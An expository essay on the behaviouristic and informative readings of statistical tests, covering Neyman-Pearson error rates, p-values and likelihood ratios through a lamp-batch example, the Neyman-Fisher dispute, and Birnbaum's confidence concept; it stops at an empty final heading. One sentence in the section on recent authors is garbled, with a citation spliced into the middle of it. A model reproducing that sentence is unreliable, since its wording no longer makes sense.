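# Behaviouristic and informative readings of statistical tests, and when each applies

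## A statistical test and two questions about its result

A statistical test is a procedure for using data to assess hypotheses about the process that produced them. Geneticists use tests to judge whether two genes lie on the same chromosome, drug regulators to judge whether a treatment works, and factories to decide which goods to ship. The methods that students learn today come mostly from two sources. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, popularized significance tests in the 1920s, and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson built a mathematical theory of testing in joint papers from 1928 onward. Textbooks usually present a single method, which *Confusion over Measures of Evidence (p's) versus Errors (α's)* (Hubbard and Bayarri, 2003) describes as an anonymous hybrid of two approaches that frequently contradict each other.

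One can judge a statistical test by how often it would lead its users into error over many uses, or one can ask how a particular result bears on the hypotheses. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions, even in a very simple example.

### The lamp manufacturer's rule

Allan Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, described a lamp manufacturer who must decide whether to put a batch of lamps on the market after testing a sample from it. (Neyman and Pearson had used this kind of industrial example in 1936, as had Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, in 1950.)

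A statistical hypothesis is a claim about the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The manufacturer has two in mind. Under H1, the tested hypothesis, exactly 4% of the lamps in the batch are defective, and he regards such a batch as good. Under H2, the alternative, exactly 10% are defective, and the batch is bad. His rule is to draw 25 lamps at random, market the batch if fewer than 3 are defective, and withhold it otherwise. If the batch is large, the probability of finding exactly $k$ defective lamps in the sample is

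$$P(k \mid \theta) = \binom{25}{k}\,\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{25-k},$$

where $\theta$ is the share of defectives in the batch, 0.04 under H1 and 0.10 under H2.

The rule can lead to two kinds of error. The manufacturer commits a type I error if he withholds a good batch, that is, if he rejects H1 when it is true. Under H1 the probabilities of zero, one and two defectives are 0.360, 0.375 and 0.188. They add up to 0.924, so the probability of three or more, which is the type I error probability, α, is 0.076. He commits a type II error if he markets a bad batch. Under H2 the same three outcomes have probabilities 0.072, 0.199 and 0.266, so the type II error probability, β, is 0.537. The power of the test is the probability that he withholds a bad batch, 1 − β, which is 0.463.

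So out of 1,000 good batches he would withhold about 76, and out of 1,000 bad ones he would market about 537. The second figure is very high, but with the same sample size he can lower it only by withholding more good batches. If he withholds at two defectives instead of three, β falls to 0.271 and α rises to 0.264. If he waits for four, α falls to 0.017 and β rises to 0.764. He needs a larger sample to lower both. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, left the balance between the two errors to the investigator, since it depends on the consequences of each.

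Real batches won't contain exactly 4% or 10% defectives, but Birnbaum pointed out that the α for a 4% batch is also an upper limit for every better batch. (With 2% defectives, the probability of withholding drops to about 0.013.) A more serious mistake is to read α, the share of good batches that the manufacturer withholds, as the share of withheld batches that are good. Suppose 950 batches in 1,000 are good. He will then withhold about 73 good batches and 23 bad ones, so roughly three quarters of the withheld batches will be good.

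### Two numbers for the sample in hand

Both α and β are fixed before anyone opens a box of lamps. Two other quantities depend on the sample.

The p-value is the probability, if the tested hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here, a more extreme result is one with more defectives. For a sample with three defectives, the p-value is the probability of three or more under H1, which is 0.076. For a sample with eight, it is about 0.0000038. The first figure equals α because the manufacturer set his cutoff at three. Goodman (1999), in *Toward Evidence-Based Medical Statistics*, traces much confusion to the resemblance between α and the p-value. Both are areas in the tail of the same distribution, but the investigator chooses where α's tail begins, while the data determine where the p-value's tail begins. Goodman also reports that most physicians he has taught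 take a p-value of 0.05 to mean a 95% or greater chance that the tested hypothesis is false. It can't mean that, because the calculation assumes the hypothesis is true.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. For H2 over H1, the binomial coefficients cancel and leave

$$\frac{P(k \mid 0.10)}{P(k \mid 0.04)} = \left(\frac{0.10}{0.04}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.90}{0.96}\right)^{25-k} = 2.5^{\,k} \times 0.9375^{\,25-k}.$$

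Each defective lamp in the sample multiplies the ratio by 2.5, and each working lamp multiplies it by a little under 0.94. A ratio above 1 favours the bad hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 favours the good one. Unlike the p-value, the ratio depends on both hypotheses, and it uses only the probability of the observed count, not the probabilities of more extreme counts.

| Defectives in 25 | Action | Probability under H1 | Probability under H2 | p-value | Likelihood ratio, H2 over H1 |
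|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | market | 0.360 | 0.072 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | market | 0.375 | 0.199 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 2 | market | 0.188 | 0.266 | 0.26 | 1.4 |
| 3 | withhold | 0.060 | 0.226 | 0.076 | 3.8 |
| 4 | withhold | 0.014 | 0.138 | 0.017 | 10 |
| 8 | withhold | 0.0000035 | 0.0018 | 0.0000038 | 509 |

The theory of error rates also uses the likelihood ratio. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that, for two hypotheses of this kind, the most powerful test at a given α rejects when the likelihood ratio passes a cutoff. Sprenger (2013), in *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference*, calls this result their fundamental lemma. Since the ratio rises with each defective lamp, the manufacturer's rule is such a test, and no other rule based on 25 lamps catches more bad batches without also withholding more good ones. But once he has used the ratio to divide the possible samples into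 two groups, he needs to know only which group his own sample falls in.

### Where the error rates and the sample part

The manufacturer withholds the batch whether the sample contains three defectives or eight, and the error probabilities of his rule are the same in both cases (α = 0.076 and β = 0.537). But three defectives are about 3.8 times as probable in a bad batch as in a good one, while eight are about 509 times as probable. Nearly everyone would say that the sample with eight is stronger evidence against the batch, and α and β don't reflect this difference.

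The p-value can't be quoted as a sharper error rate, because the guarantee attached to α requires the user to set α in advance, as Grünwald (2022) explains in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*. Suppose the manufacturer who found eight defectives announces that he withheld the batch "at level 0.0000038". He would also have withheld it at seven, five or three defectives, so his policy holds back about 76 in every 1,000 good batches, not four in a million, whatever this particular sample looked like. Hubbard and Bayarri conclude that under Neyman and Pearson's theory only whether the p-value fell below α matters, not its specific value. They regard this as the theory's main drawback in applied research, though they think it suits quality control perfectly well.

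Someone who heard only that the manufacturer had withheld the batch would have some evidence that it was bad. The probability of withholding is 0.463 for a bad batch and 0.076 for a good one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 6. The verdict alone therefore overstates the evidence against the batch when the count in the sample is three, and vastly understates it when the count is eight.

With two defectives, the verdict even conflicts with the evidence from the sample. The manufacturer markets the batch, although two defectives are about 1.4 times as probable in a bad batch as in a good one. Someone who heard only "marketed" would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 in favour of a *good* batch. The manufacturer hasn't obviously made a mistake. If he withheld every batch whose sample favoured H2, however slightly, he would hold back 264 of every 1,000 good batches, and he may well be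 unable to afford that. His reasons for marketing the batch include the cost of withholding it, and he can market it without thinking that the sample is evidence that the batch is good.

The first question is how well this rule performs over many batches, which the figures 0.076 and 0.537 answer. The second is what this sample indicates about this batch. The figures 1.4, 3.8 and 509 answer that, at least if the likelihood ratio is a good measure of evidence, which is disputed. Birnbaum granted that the ratio has an intuitively plausible reading in a problem with two hypotheses like these, though by 1977 he preferred a different account of evidence. Greenland (2023), in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, doubts that any single measure captures everything people mean by evidence. The choice of measure hardly matters for comparing three defectives with eight, since the p-value and the likelihood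 ratio put them in the same order.

How probable it is that the batch is bad is a separate question from these two. Sprenger, following the biostatistician Richard Royall, distinguishes three questions about data: what to believe, what to do, and when data count as evidence for a hypothesis. Deciding what to believe also requires knowing how common bad batches are. If one batch in twenty is bad, the odds before testing are 1 to 19. Three defectives multiply those odds by 3.8, which gives a probability of about 17% that the batch is bad, and eight defectives raise it to about 96%. In a factory where half of all batches are bad, three defectives would already give 79%. The likelihood ratio of 3.8 is the same in both factories, and so are α and β. What the manufacturer should do depends on all of this and on the money at stake.

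### The two readings and their names

On the **behaviouristic reading**, a test is a rule for acting, justified by how seldom it errs over many uses. On the **informative reading**, a test result is a statement of how the observed data bear on the hypotheses. The mathematics of the lamp example is the same on both, but the readings differ over what "reject H1" means and which numbers belong in the report.

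The two readings have no settled names in the literature. Birnbaum called them "behavioral" and "evidential" in 1977. In 1961 and 1962 he had used "informative inference" for the task of recognising and reporting, in objective terms, the features of an experiment's outcome that are evidence about the hypotheses of interest. Neyman defended the behaviouristic reading as "inductive behaviour", a name he chose to contrast with the "inductive inference" that Fisher wanted from tests. Goodman distinguishes a long-run perspective, which groups the observed result with others that might have occurred, from a short-run perspective, which evaluates the single result.

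More recent authors draw the line in similar places. *E-values as statistical evidence* holds that evidence plays no real role in Neyman and Pearson's theory, which contains *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026)

 adds, only decisions, risks and error probabilities. *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (2026) makes the same point about individual studies, whose outcomes carry no evidential value within that theory. A further pair of words, "performance" and "probative", appears in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026). "Performance" matches the behaviouristic reading. "Probative" is narrower than "informative": it belongs to the approach of the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who uses error rates to assess how well a test probed for error in the case at hand.

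Greenland applies the distinction to the p-value itself. A "divergence" p-value describes how far the observed data are from what a hypothesis predicts, and a "decision" p-value is used to apply a rule with known error rates. In simple problems the two are numerically equal, so people seldom tell them apart. For example, the lamp manufacturer's 0.076 can describe a sample with three defectives or serve as the threshold of a policy.

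Someone who treats an error rate as the strength of the evidence about the batch in hand will count three defectives and eight as equally strong evidence against it. But if he judges each sample only by how striking it looks, with no rule fixed beforehand, he may have no idea how often he will ship bad lamps or hold back good ones.

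## Tests as rules of behaviour: Neyman's argument and Fisher's objections

Neyman and Pearson opened their 1933 paper with a disagreement between two French mathematicians. Joseph Bertrand had asked how to tell whether stars that look close together form a real system. The common method was to calculate how probable so close a grouping would be if the stars were scattered at random, and to infer a system if that probability was very small. Bertrand thought no such test could be reliable, but Émile Borel thought one could be, as long as the investigator picked a feature of the data that was in some sense remarkable.

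Neyman and Pearson suspected that Bertrand and Borel were answering different questions. They sided with Bertrand if the purpose of a test is to find out whether a particular group of stars is a system. They argued that a small probability under chance isn't by itself evidence of another cause, because when a measurement varies continuously, every exact value has probability zero, so any arrangement of stars would look singular. But they sided with Borel if the purpose is to find rules for behaving towards hypotheses, such that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often ...". Their example was a rule with a fixed cutoff, like the lamp manufacturer's. They wrote that we can't learn from such a rule whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case. But they could often prove that someone who follows it will reject true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times,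 and will reject false ones often enough.

Neyman and Pearson's argument from zero probabilities is too weak to support the conclusion they drew from it. It shows that the probability of the exact data under one hypothesis can't measure the evidence against that hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out comparing how well two hypotheses predict the data. Neyman and Pearson themselves used this comparison to construct their best tests.

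### From error rates to average loss

The mathematics of Neyman and Pearson's 1933 theory does not include the harm that errors cause. They compared the choice between the two kinds of error with an old problem of Laplace's, how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine. Abraham Wald included the harm in the mathematics in his 1950 book on statistical decision functions.

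A decision function $f$ assigns an action $f(x)$ to every possible observation $x$. A loss function $L(\theta, a)$ gives the cost of action $a$ when the unknown quantity has the value $\theta$. The **risk** of the rule is its average loss over the observations that might occur:

$$R(\theta, f) = \sum_x L(\theta, f(x))\, P(x \mid \theta).$$

A test is the special case with two actions. Suppose correct actions cause no loss, a wrongful rejection causes a loss of $c_1$, and a wrongful acceptance causes a loss of $c_2$. The risk is $c_1\alpha$ when the tested hypothesis is true and $c_2\beta$ when the alternative is true. If the lamp manufacturer loses $1,000 by withholding a good batch and $400 by marketing a bad one, his rule has a risk of $76 for good batches and $215 for bad ones. Waiting for a fourth defective lamp would change these to $17 and $306.

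Neither rule is better in both cases, so he needs another principle to choose between them. He might prefer the rule with the smaller maximum risk (the minimax principle), which here means keeping the cutoff at three. Or, if he knows how common bad batches are, he can use that frequency to weight the two risks and average them.

Wald's theory covers estimation, choices among many actions, and experiments that the investigator can stop or continue after each observation, as well as tests. But risk is still an average over possible samples, and in this respect Wald kept to the behaviouristic reading. Lehmann (1995), in *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy*, quotes him as saying that the adoption of a decision function may be termed "inductive behavior", a phrase he took from Neyman.

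### Neyman's argument

Neyman coined the phrase "inductive behavior" in 1937 as a teaching aid, to help people understand confidence intervals. Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, made it the centre of a general account of research. He set out to "anatomize" the last phase of a scientific study, which people usually call inductive reasoning.

Neyman found three mental processes in what is called inductive reasoning. First, the scientist imagines several sets of hypotheses that might account for the phenomena. This takes creativity and a good memory, but it isn't reasoning in the sense that proving a theorem is. Next, the scientist deduces what each set would lead one to observe and compares this with the data. Working out these consequences is reasoning, but it is deductive. Finally, the scientist decides to do something, perhaps only to adopt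 an attitude towards the hypotheses until new experiments come in. Neyman called this step an act of will. He concluded that "inductive reasoning" is a misnomer for adjusting behaviour to observations.

The rest of the argument concerns how a scientist should choose the rule he follows at the final step. Neyman thought that advocates of inductive reasoning all believed in some universally valid formula for how strongly to believe a hypothesis, but disagreed about which formula it was. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist who developed a theory of probability as reasonable belief, proposed Bayes' formula with particular prior probabilities. Fisher rejected that and offered p-values and likelihood instead. Neyman saw no way to settle this dispute and considered it useless to regulate private beliefs by a dogmatic formula.

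Neyman also denied that beliefs alone should determine actions. When he set off on a pleasure trip by aeroplane, he was firmly convinced that it would not end in an accident, but he bought insurance because of what an accident would mean. If consequences matter in this way, a rule should be judged by what will happen to people who use it. For every possible state of the world, one can calculate how often a rule will lead to each action. Neyman called this set of probabilities the rule's performance characteristic. It includes, for example, how often a rule will prescribe mass vaccination when the vaccine is dangerously toxic, and how often it will lead to abandoning a vaccine that protects 95% of children. Someone who knows these frequencies for all the available rules can pick the one that suits his own preferences and beliefs, without a statistician telling him what to believe.

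The last part of this position is probably the best argument for the behaviouristic reading, because people with very different opinions about a vaccine can agree on how often a rule would approve a toxic one. But the insurance example shows only that belief isn't enough to determine action, not that belief is unnecessary, as Neyman wanted. He would presumably have acted differently if he had thought a crash likely. A Bayesian who weighs each possible loss by its probability can also explain the purchase, and would still want to know how the evidence bears on the probability of a crash.

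Even if Neyman is right that the final decision is an act of will that nobody can deduce from data, the data may still support it well or badly. One can ask how well they support it before asking what to do.

Neyman also used the term "action" very broadly. The main example from his own research was a study of how galaxies are distributed in space, in which he and his colleagues "more or less abandoned (an act of will!)" a model that fitted the photographs poorly, then decided to give it another chance with different assumptions about observational error. If abandoning a model counts as an action, then so does concluding that the model is wrong, and inductive behaviour becomes hard to distinguish from inference. Neyman would answer that they differ in their justification, because inductive behaviour is justified by the frequencies of error and needs no measure of belief or support.

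### Fisher's mice and shrimps

To show that even his opponent behaved inductively, Neyman took apart several worked examples from Fisher's textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. One of them concerns mice. Breeders had made crosses in four ways, and each produced offspring of four kinds (black or brown, with a uniform or a piebald coat). Fisher wanted to know whether the four kinds appeared in the same proportions whichever way the cross was made. He used the chi-square statistic, which compares each observed count $O$ in the table of 16 with the count $E$ that the hypothesis of equal proportions would lead one to expect:

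$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}.$$

The result was 21.832. A table of this size has 9 degrees of freedom, meaning 9 of its counts can vary freely once the row and column totals are fixed. For such a table, chance alone produces a value above about 21.67 once in a hundred times, so the p-value was just under 0.01. Fisher concluded that the departures from equal proportions "are not fortuitous".

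Neyman pointed out that this doesn't follow. Even if the proportions were exactly equal, about one experiment in a hundred would give a p-value below 0.01. Fisher took a calculated risk by making the assertion anyway. He would go on to design experiments assuming that some kinds of mice survive better than others, and if they didn't, the result would be what Neyman called "some unpleasantness".

Fisher could have accepted nearly all of this. Everyone agrees that an inductive conclusion goes beyond its premises, so pointing out that induction isn't deduction is unlikely to change the mind of someone who believes in it. But Neyman also cited a remark that fits badly with Fisher's reputation. Fisher wrote that once a deviation is clearly significant, it makes no practical difference whether the p-value is 0.01 or 0.000001. On an informative reading, these two results are very different. Neyman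 read the remark as an automatic rule to reject whenever the p-value falls below 0.01, and he thought the rule was too automatic. He wanted the threshold to depend on the problem. If a false rejection would have grave consequences, the investigator might use 0.001. In other problems, a threshold of 0.01 gives less than an even chance of detecting an important departure from the hypothesis, and relaxing it to 0.02 or 0.05 might raise that chance to 0.8.

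Neyman's complaint that Fisher ignored power is clearest in an example about *Gammarus*, a small shrimp. Fisher had counts of black-eyed and red-eyed animals in 33 families and asked whether the ratio was the same in all of them. Chi-square was 35.620 with 32 degrees of freedom, which by Fisher's approximation is half a standard deviation above the value expected if the ratios were equal. He concluded that effectively all the families agreed. But families that differ to an important degree can also produce an unremarkable chi-square, and Fisher hadn't calculated how often they would. If they often would, Neyman wrote, the proper summary is that the experiment was too small to justify any definite attitude.

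This complaint is convincing, and it doesn't depend on the behaviouristic reading. Someone with no decision to make, who only wants to know what the shrimp counts indicate about the families, still needs to know whether the counts could have revealed a difference.

### Fisher's objections

The dispute was two decades old when Neyman published this analysis. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, Fisher (1955) attacked three phrases that he thought had misled mathematicians without personal contact with the natural sciences: "repeated sampling from the same population", errors of the "second kind", and "inductive behavior". More generally, he charged that Neyman and Wald had reinterpreted tests of significance as acceptance procedures, the rules that factories and buyers use to accept or refuse goods.

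Part of Fisher's charge was political. He compared his opponents' outlook with that of Russians, who he said learn that pure science should serve a five-year plan, and said that Americans too easily confuse drawing correct conclusions with speeding up production or saving money. According to *The philosophy behind hypothesis testing*, a post from the Cambridge Statistical Laboratory, Fisher had spoken on the BBC in 1948 about Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who used his influence with Stalin against geneticists, and he came to associate the Polish-trained Neyman with the subordination of science to the state. This was unfair to Neyman, but Fisher also had serious arguments.

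One of Fisher's objections concerns repetition. The lamp manufacturer draws sample after sample, but a geneticist who has bred some mice has only one table of counts, and the population from which further tables would come exists only in her model. Rubin (2020), in *Repeated Sampling from the Same Population?*, cites five works, from 1945 to 1960, in which Fisher raised this objection.

The long-run argument can hold without repetitions of the same experiment. Suppose a scientist independently tests 100 true hypotheses at a level of 0.05 and another 100 at 0.01, all on different subjects. She should expect about six false rejections, and over a long career the share of true hypotheses she rejects will settle near the average of the levels she used. Her tests form a real series, but its error rate describes her career, and a reader who wants to know about the mice may not care about it.

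Fisher objected to the concept of errors of the second kind because nobody can calculate their frequency or size from the tested hypothesis alone. He thought the concept arose only because people confused tests of significance with acceptance sampling. He also called it a well-known fallacy to conclude from a test of significance that the tested hypothesis is established.

Fisher also objected to introducing costs into scientific inference at all. A manufacturer knows what a bad shipment costs, but a scientist who publishes a finding can't foresee who will use it or for what, and so can't say how much harm an error would do. In his view, conclusions should convince any rational reader, whatever that reader intends to do with them. I think this is his best argument against inductive behaviour, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets probability.

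### Neyman's reply

Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, answered most of these points within months. He agreed that the tested hypothesis alone doesn't determine the probability of the second kind of error, and said this was why a testing problem must also specify which alternatives are admissible. He argued that no purely probabilistic theory of tests is possible without alternatives. For example, a geneticist could ignore her mice, spin a roulette wheel, and reject the hypothesis on 5% of spins. Her test would be worthless, but its type I error probability would be exactly 0.05. The flaw would show only in the type II error probability, which would be 0.95 under every alternative.

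Neyman then turned the charge of fallacy against Fisher. In the early 1930s Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates had recommended factorial field trials, which test several treatments at once, with three or fewer replicates. Such a trial can reveal interactions, for instance that nitrogen helps a crop more when phosphate is also present. If the interactions weren't significant, Fisher and Yates reported average effects as though there were none. Neyman had calculated in 1935 that with only three replicates this procedure could produce entirely misleading results far more often than one would expect from the significance level. He noted with some pleasure that by 1937 Fisher was considering six replicates.

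Fisher had also accused him of illogic over intervals. Before the data are in, both men could agree that a certain procedure has a 95% probability of producing an interval that contains the true mean. Fisher thought that one could then insert the observed numbers and say that the mean lies between, for example, 92.99 and 93.01 with 95% probability. Neyman replied with a coin. The probability of exactly one head in two throws is one half. If both throws come up heads, inserting the observed number gives the statement that two equals one with probability one half. In general, a probability statement about a random quantity stops being valid when one replaces the quantity with its observed value. The 1933 claim that a rule tells us nothing about the particular case rests on the same idea. (Fisher's early position was closer to Neyman's than either man later admitted. Zabell (1992) describes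 the original version of Fisher's argument as virtually indistinguishable from Neyman's confidence approach, and as a blend of inferential and behaviourist viewpoints.)

Neyman answered the objection about costs by pointing out that Laplace and Gauss had used cost functions long before the five-year plans. Gauss compared estimating a quantity to a game of chance in which one can only lose, measured the loss by the square of the error, and used this to justify the method of least squares, which scientists of every nationality use. This rebuts Fisher's remark about Russians and Americans, but not his argument about unforeseen uses. Gauss chose the square because it was the simplest suitable function, and he admitted that the choice was partly arbitrary, so his loss function hardly measures how much an error would harm the people who rely on the estimate.

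The performance characteristic of 1957 is a better answer, since it lists error frequencies without weighing how serious each error is and lets each user choose a rule. But a reader usually sees a published paper after the rule has been chosen. If the paper reports only that a hypothesis was rejected at the 5% level, a reader who would have wanted a 0.1% level can't tell whether the data would have led to rejection at that level too. She needs a report on the particular result, either the p-value or the data.

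### How behaviouristic were the founders?

Pearson also replied to Fisher. He wrote that the "original heresy", by which he meant the insistence on alternative hypotheses, had been his own and not Neyman's. He recalled that the idea came to him while he was looking over an experimental plot of blackcurrants. He had been trying to express what scientists need from tests, and he and Neyman noticed the parallel with acceptance sampling only later. He agreed with Fisher that a test in science is "a means of learning", and he remarked that inductive behaviour was Neyman's field rather than his.

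Mayo (1992), in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*, collects the evidence on Pearson and concludes that he rejected the behaviouristic philosophy while keeping the methods. Her best example is a problem Pearson discussed in 1947, about a trial of two kinds of naval shell that nobody plans to repeat. Two of the twelve shells of one kind fail to pierce an armour plate, and so do five of the eight shells of the other.

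Pearson analysed the result in two ways. In the first, he took the seven failures as given and calculated that about 5.2% of random divisions of the twenty shells into groups of twelve and eight would put two or fewer failures in the larger group. In the second, he treated the shells as separate samples from two production processes and got 2.5%. A strict rule at the 5% level would accept the hypothesis of no difference on the first analysis and reject it on the second. Pearson thought that no responsible statistician would follow an automatic rule here, and that either figure should raise considerable doubt about the inferior shell.

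Pearson also asked why people use tests on isolated results. Imagining repetitions might help them think clearly about the case, or they might be content to keep their errors rare over many different investigations. He declined to "dogmatize", but Mayo argues that his practice shows he favoured the first explanation. That seems right to me about the shells, though she has her own position to defend.

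By the 1970s Pearson was more explicit. Birnbaum discussed drafts of his own 1977 paper with Pearson and found hints of the informative reading in Pearson's work. In a 1974 note, which Mayo reproduces, Pearson agreed that his papers contained "signs of evidentiality". He thought that he, or he and Neyman together, should have stated the difference between the two interpretations clearly, and he complained that people had concentrated on the behavioural one, often "to an absurd extent".

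The joint papers contain such signs as well. A few pages after introducing rules of behaviour, the 1933 paper says that in practice people accept or reject a hypothesis "with varying degrees of confidence", or decide to remain in doubt. A rule with two outcomes does not allow for degrees of confidence. The first joint paper, of 1928, warns against thoughtlessly rejecting every hypothesis with a p-value of 0.01 or less, although a note by Neyman at the end says that much of the work was Pearson's alone.

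In his 1950 textbook, Neyman wrote that to accept a hypothesis means *only* to decide on one action rather than another, and doesn't imply believing it. But Lehmann found that Neyman didn't write this way about astronomy. A 1961 paper on clusters of galaxies that Neyman co-wrote reports "strong evidence" that some clusters are unstable, and puts the chance of error in asserting this at less than one in a hundred. Lehmann concluded that Neyman carried his argument too far and contradicted his own practice. In 1976 Neyman said that he used "decision" or "conclusion", whichever word came to mind.

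Neyman's remarks on confirmation are more than loose wording, because he tied confirmation to a test's power. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed to measure how far data confirm a hypothesis. In response, Neyman (1955), in *The Problem of Inductive Inference*, asked whether a hypothesis is confirmed when a test fails to reject it. He answered that one can't reasonably call the result anything like a confirmation if the test had only a slim chance of detecting a departure from the hypothesis. It would be "radically different" if the power were greater than 0.95. A year later he told Fisher that power has three main uses, which are finding the best tests, comparing rival ones, and deciding when a non-rejection confirms a hypothesis.

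A test with α = 0.05 fails to reject a true hypothesis 95% of the time. If its power against some alternative is 0.95, it fails to reject the hypothesis only 5% of the time when that alternative is true, so non-rejection is 19 times as probable under the hypothesis as under the alternative. If the power is 0.20, the two probabilities are 95% and 80%, and non-rejection hardly helps to distinguish the hypothesis from the alternative. Neyman was using an error rate to say how a result bears on a hypothesis, which is very close to the informative reading and hard to reconcile with the 1933 statement that a rule gives no information about the particular case. Mayo later developed the same idea in her notion of severity.

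Commentators disagree about how behaviouristic Neyman was. Mayo, in a blog post about him, calls his behaviourism largely a fable, though one with some substance. Kyburg (1977), in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities*, held that the founders deliberately and explicitly presented a theory of rational behaviour, and that Neyman had become ever more insistent on it. Both descriptions fit part of the record. Neyman called results evidence and said when they confirm, but he offered the advice about power as guidance for people's "intuitive confidence", and he justified trust in a test by its long-run performance. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, written in his eighties, still describes the final task of statistics as deducing rules for adjusting our actions to observations.

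## Test results as evidence: Birnbaum's distinction

Neyman's 1977 paper appeared in an issue of *Synthese* in memory of Allan Birnbaum, who had died the year before. The issue also contains Birnbaum's own last paper, which is the source of the lamp manufacturer example, and replies to it by several statisticians. Birnbaum accepted the mathematics of Neyman and Pearson's theory and thought that scientists had good reasons to use it. But he found it difficult or impossible to think of clear examples of inductive behaviour in ordinary research. He concluded that there were two Neyman-Pearson theories with the same mathematics, and that scientists mostly relied on the one that nobody had worked out.

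### Deciding to and deciding that

Birnbaum's main example is a geneticist who wants to know whether two genes lie on the same chromosome, which geneticists call linkage. He tests the hypothesis H1 that there is no linkage. The data lead him to reject H1, and he publishes a paper that summarizes them and reports very strong evidence for linkage. When the lamp manufacturer rejects H1, a batch of lamps stays in the warehouse, but the geneticist's rejection leads to no comparable action. He and his colleagues take "reject" to mean that the data give "appreciable but limited support" to linkage, and they know that later studies might reverse his judgement.

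Birnbaum illustrated the difference with a contrast he credited to Bernard Norton. The manufacturer decides *to* withhold the batch, while the geneticist decides *that* strong evidence supports linkage. Birnbaum rejected the view, which a pragmatist might hold, that deciding a claim is well supported just means deciding to act as if it were true, but he said little about why. Smith (1977), in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, gives a better argument, although he disagreed with Birnbaum about much else. Like Neyman's example of aeroplane insurance, it depends on what is at stake. Smith took his local bus service for granted when he was only going shopping, but allowed at least an extra hour when he was taking a friend to catch a plane. His evidence about the buses was the same on both days, so his willingness to rely on them can't have been a measure of that evidence.

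Birnbaum quotes the British statistician D. R. Cox, who granted in 1958 that one could stretch the word "decision" to cover inference, since anyone who draws an inference decides to make a statement. But decision theory starts from a list of the possible decisions, whereas in inference, Cox thought, much of the difficulty lies in working out which kinds of statement are useful and exactly what they mean.

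John Tukey, an American statistician, contrasted decisions with conclusions in a 1955 dinner talk, published five years later. According to Lakens (2022), in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*, a decision for Tukey is a choice to "act for the present as if" something were so, which people can make even when they are very unsure that it is. For example, a researcher with plenty of other ideas might drop one after a single unsuccessful study, even if the study had a 20% chance of missing the effect. A conclusion is a statement that scientists accept until "unusually strong evidence to the contrary arises", and they reach it without considering the consequences. Tukey wanted conclusions partly because scientists can no longer meet in one room to weigh all the evidence together, so they need to send one another results they can build on.

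Tukey's conclusions require more than statistical evidence. Birnbaum noted that the geneticist must also judge whether his statistical model suits the situation and whether linkage fits the rest of what geneticists know. In a long line of research, conclusions and decisions are also hard to separate. Lakens would like to build only on established findings, but he often has to decide that an uncertain one is worth building on. Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, thought the distinction clear enough as a description but too blurred to guide the choice of a method.

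Kiefer (1977), in *The Foundations of Statistics Are There Any?*, went further and called such distinctions either illusory or a product of practical difficulties in defining the problem. A scientist who publishes an inconclusive result still has to choose the next experiment, and Kiefer thought that treating the published evidence as a final product avoided this choice. He was right that research continues, but this doesn't answer Fisher's point that a scientist can't foresee how others will use a finding. Lindley (1977), in *The Distinction between Inference and Decision*, gave the best reason for separating inference from decision, even though he held that inferences matter only because of their potential use in action. Every decision that depends on an unknown quantity requires the same statement of what the data indicate about it, so one person can work out that statement without knowing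 which decisions others face.

### The confidence concept

The informative reading needs some account of when evidence is strong. Birnbaum offered a condition that he called the **confidence concept**. A concept of statistical evidence is not plausible, he held, unless it meets two requirements:

- if H1 is true, it finds "strong evidence for H2 as against H1" with small probability (α);
- if H2 is true, it finds such evidence with much larger probability (1 − β).

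Neyman's roulette wheel, which rejects the hypothesis on 5% of spins whether or not it is true, meets the first requirement but fails the second. The condition rules out bad concepts of evidence without defining a good one, and Birnbaum didn't claim that anyone could give a precise theory of such a concept.

Birnbaum illustrated it by saying how he would interpret particular results. He wrote each result in the form (reject H1 for H2, α, β), because the word "reject" alone leaves out how reliable the test was. The table below lists his interpretations, along with a likelihood ratio he did not calculate, based only on which hypothesis was rejected. This ratio is (1 − β)/α in favour of H2 when the test rejects H1, and (1 − α)/β in favour of H1 when it rejects H2.

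| Verdict | (α, β) | Birnbaum's reading | Likelihood ratio from the verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| reject H1 | (0, 0.2) | conclusive | infinite |
| reject H1 | (0.01, 0.2) | very strong | 80 |
| reject H1 | (0.05, 0.05) | strong | 19 |
| reject H1 | (0.06, 0.08) | strong | 15 |
| reject H2 | (0.06, 0.08) | strong | 12 |
| reject H1 | (0.1, 0) | weak | 10 |
| reject H2 | (0, 0.2) | weak | 5 |
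| reject H1 | (0.5, 0.5) | worthless | 1 |

The pair (0, 0.2) appears twice. A test with α = 0 never rejects a true H1, so if it rejects H1, H1 must be false. But the same test favors H1 one time in five when H2 is true, so a result favoring H1 is much weaker evidence. A test with error probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) is no better than tossing a coin.

Birnbaum's grades follow the same order as the ratios, so his readings are reasonable for a reader who has only the verdict. He moves from "weak" to "strong" between ratios of 10 and 12, but he probably didn't intend so fine a boundary. The lamp manufacturer's verdict that a batch is bad has a ratio of about 6, so Birnbaum would presumably have called it weak evidence.

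### One pair of error rates, many outcomes

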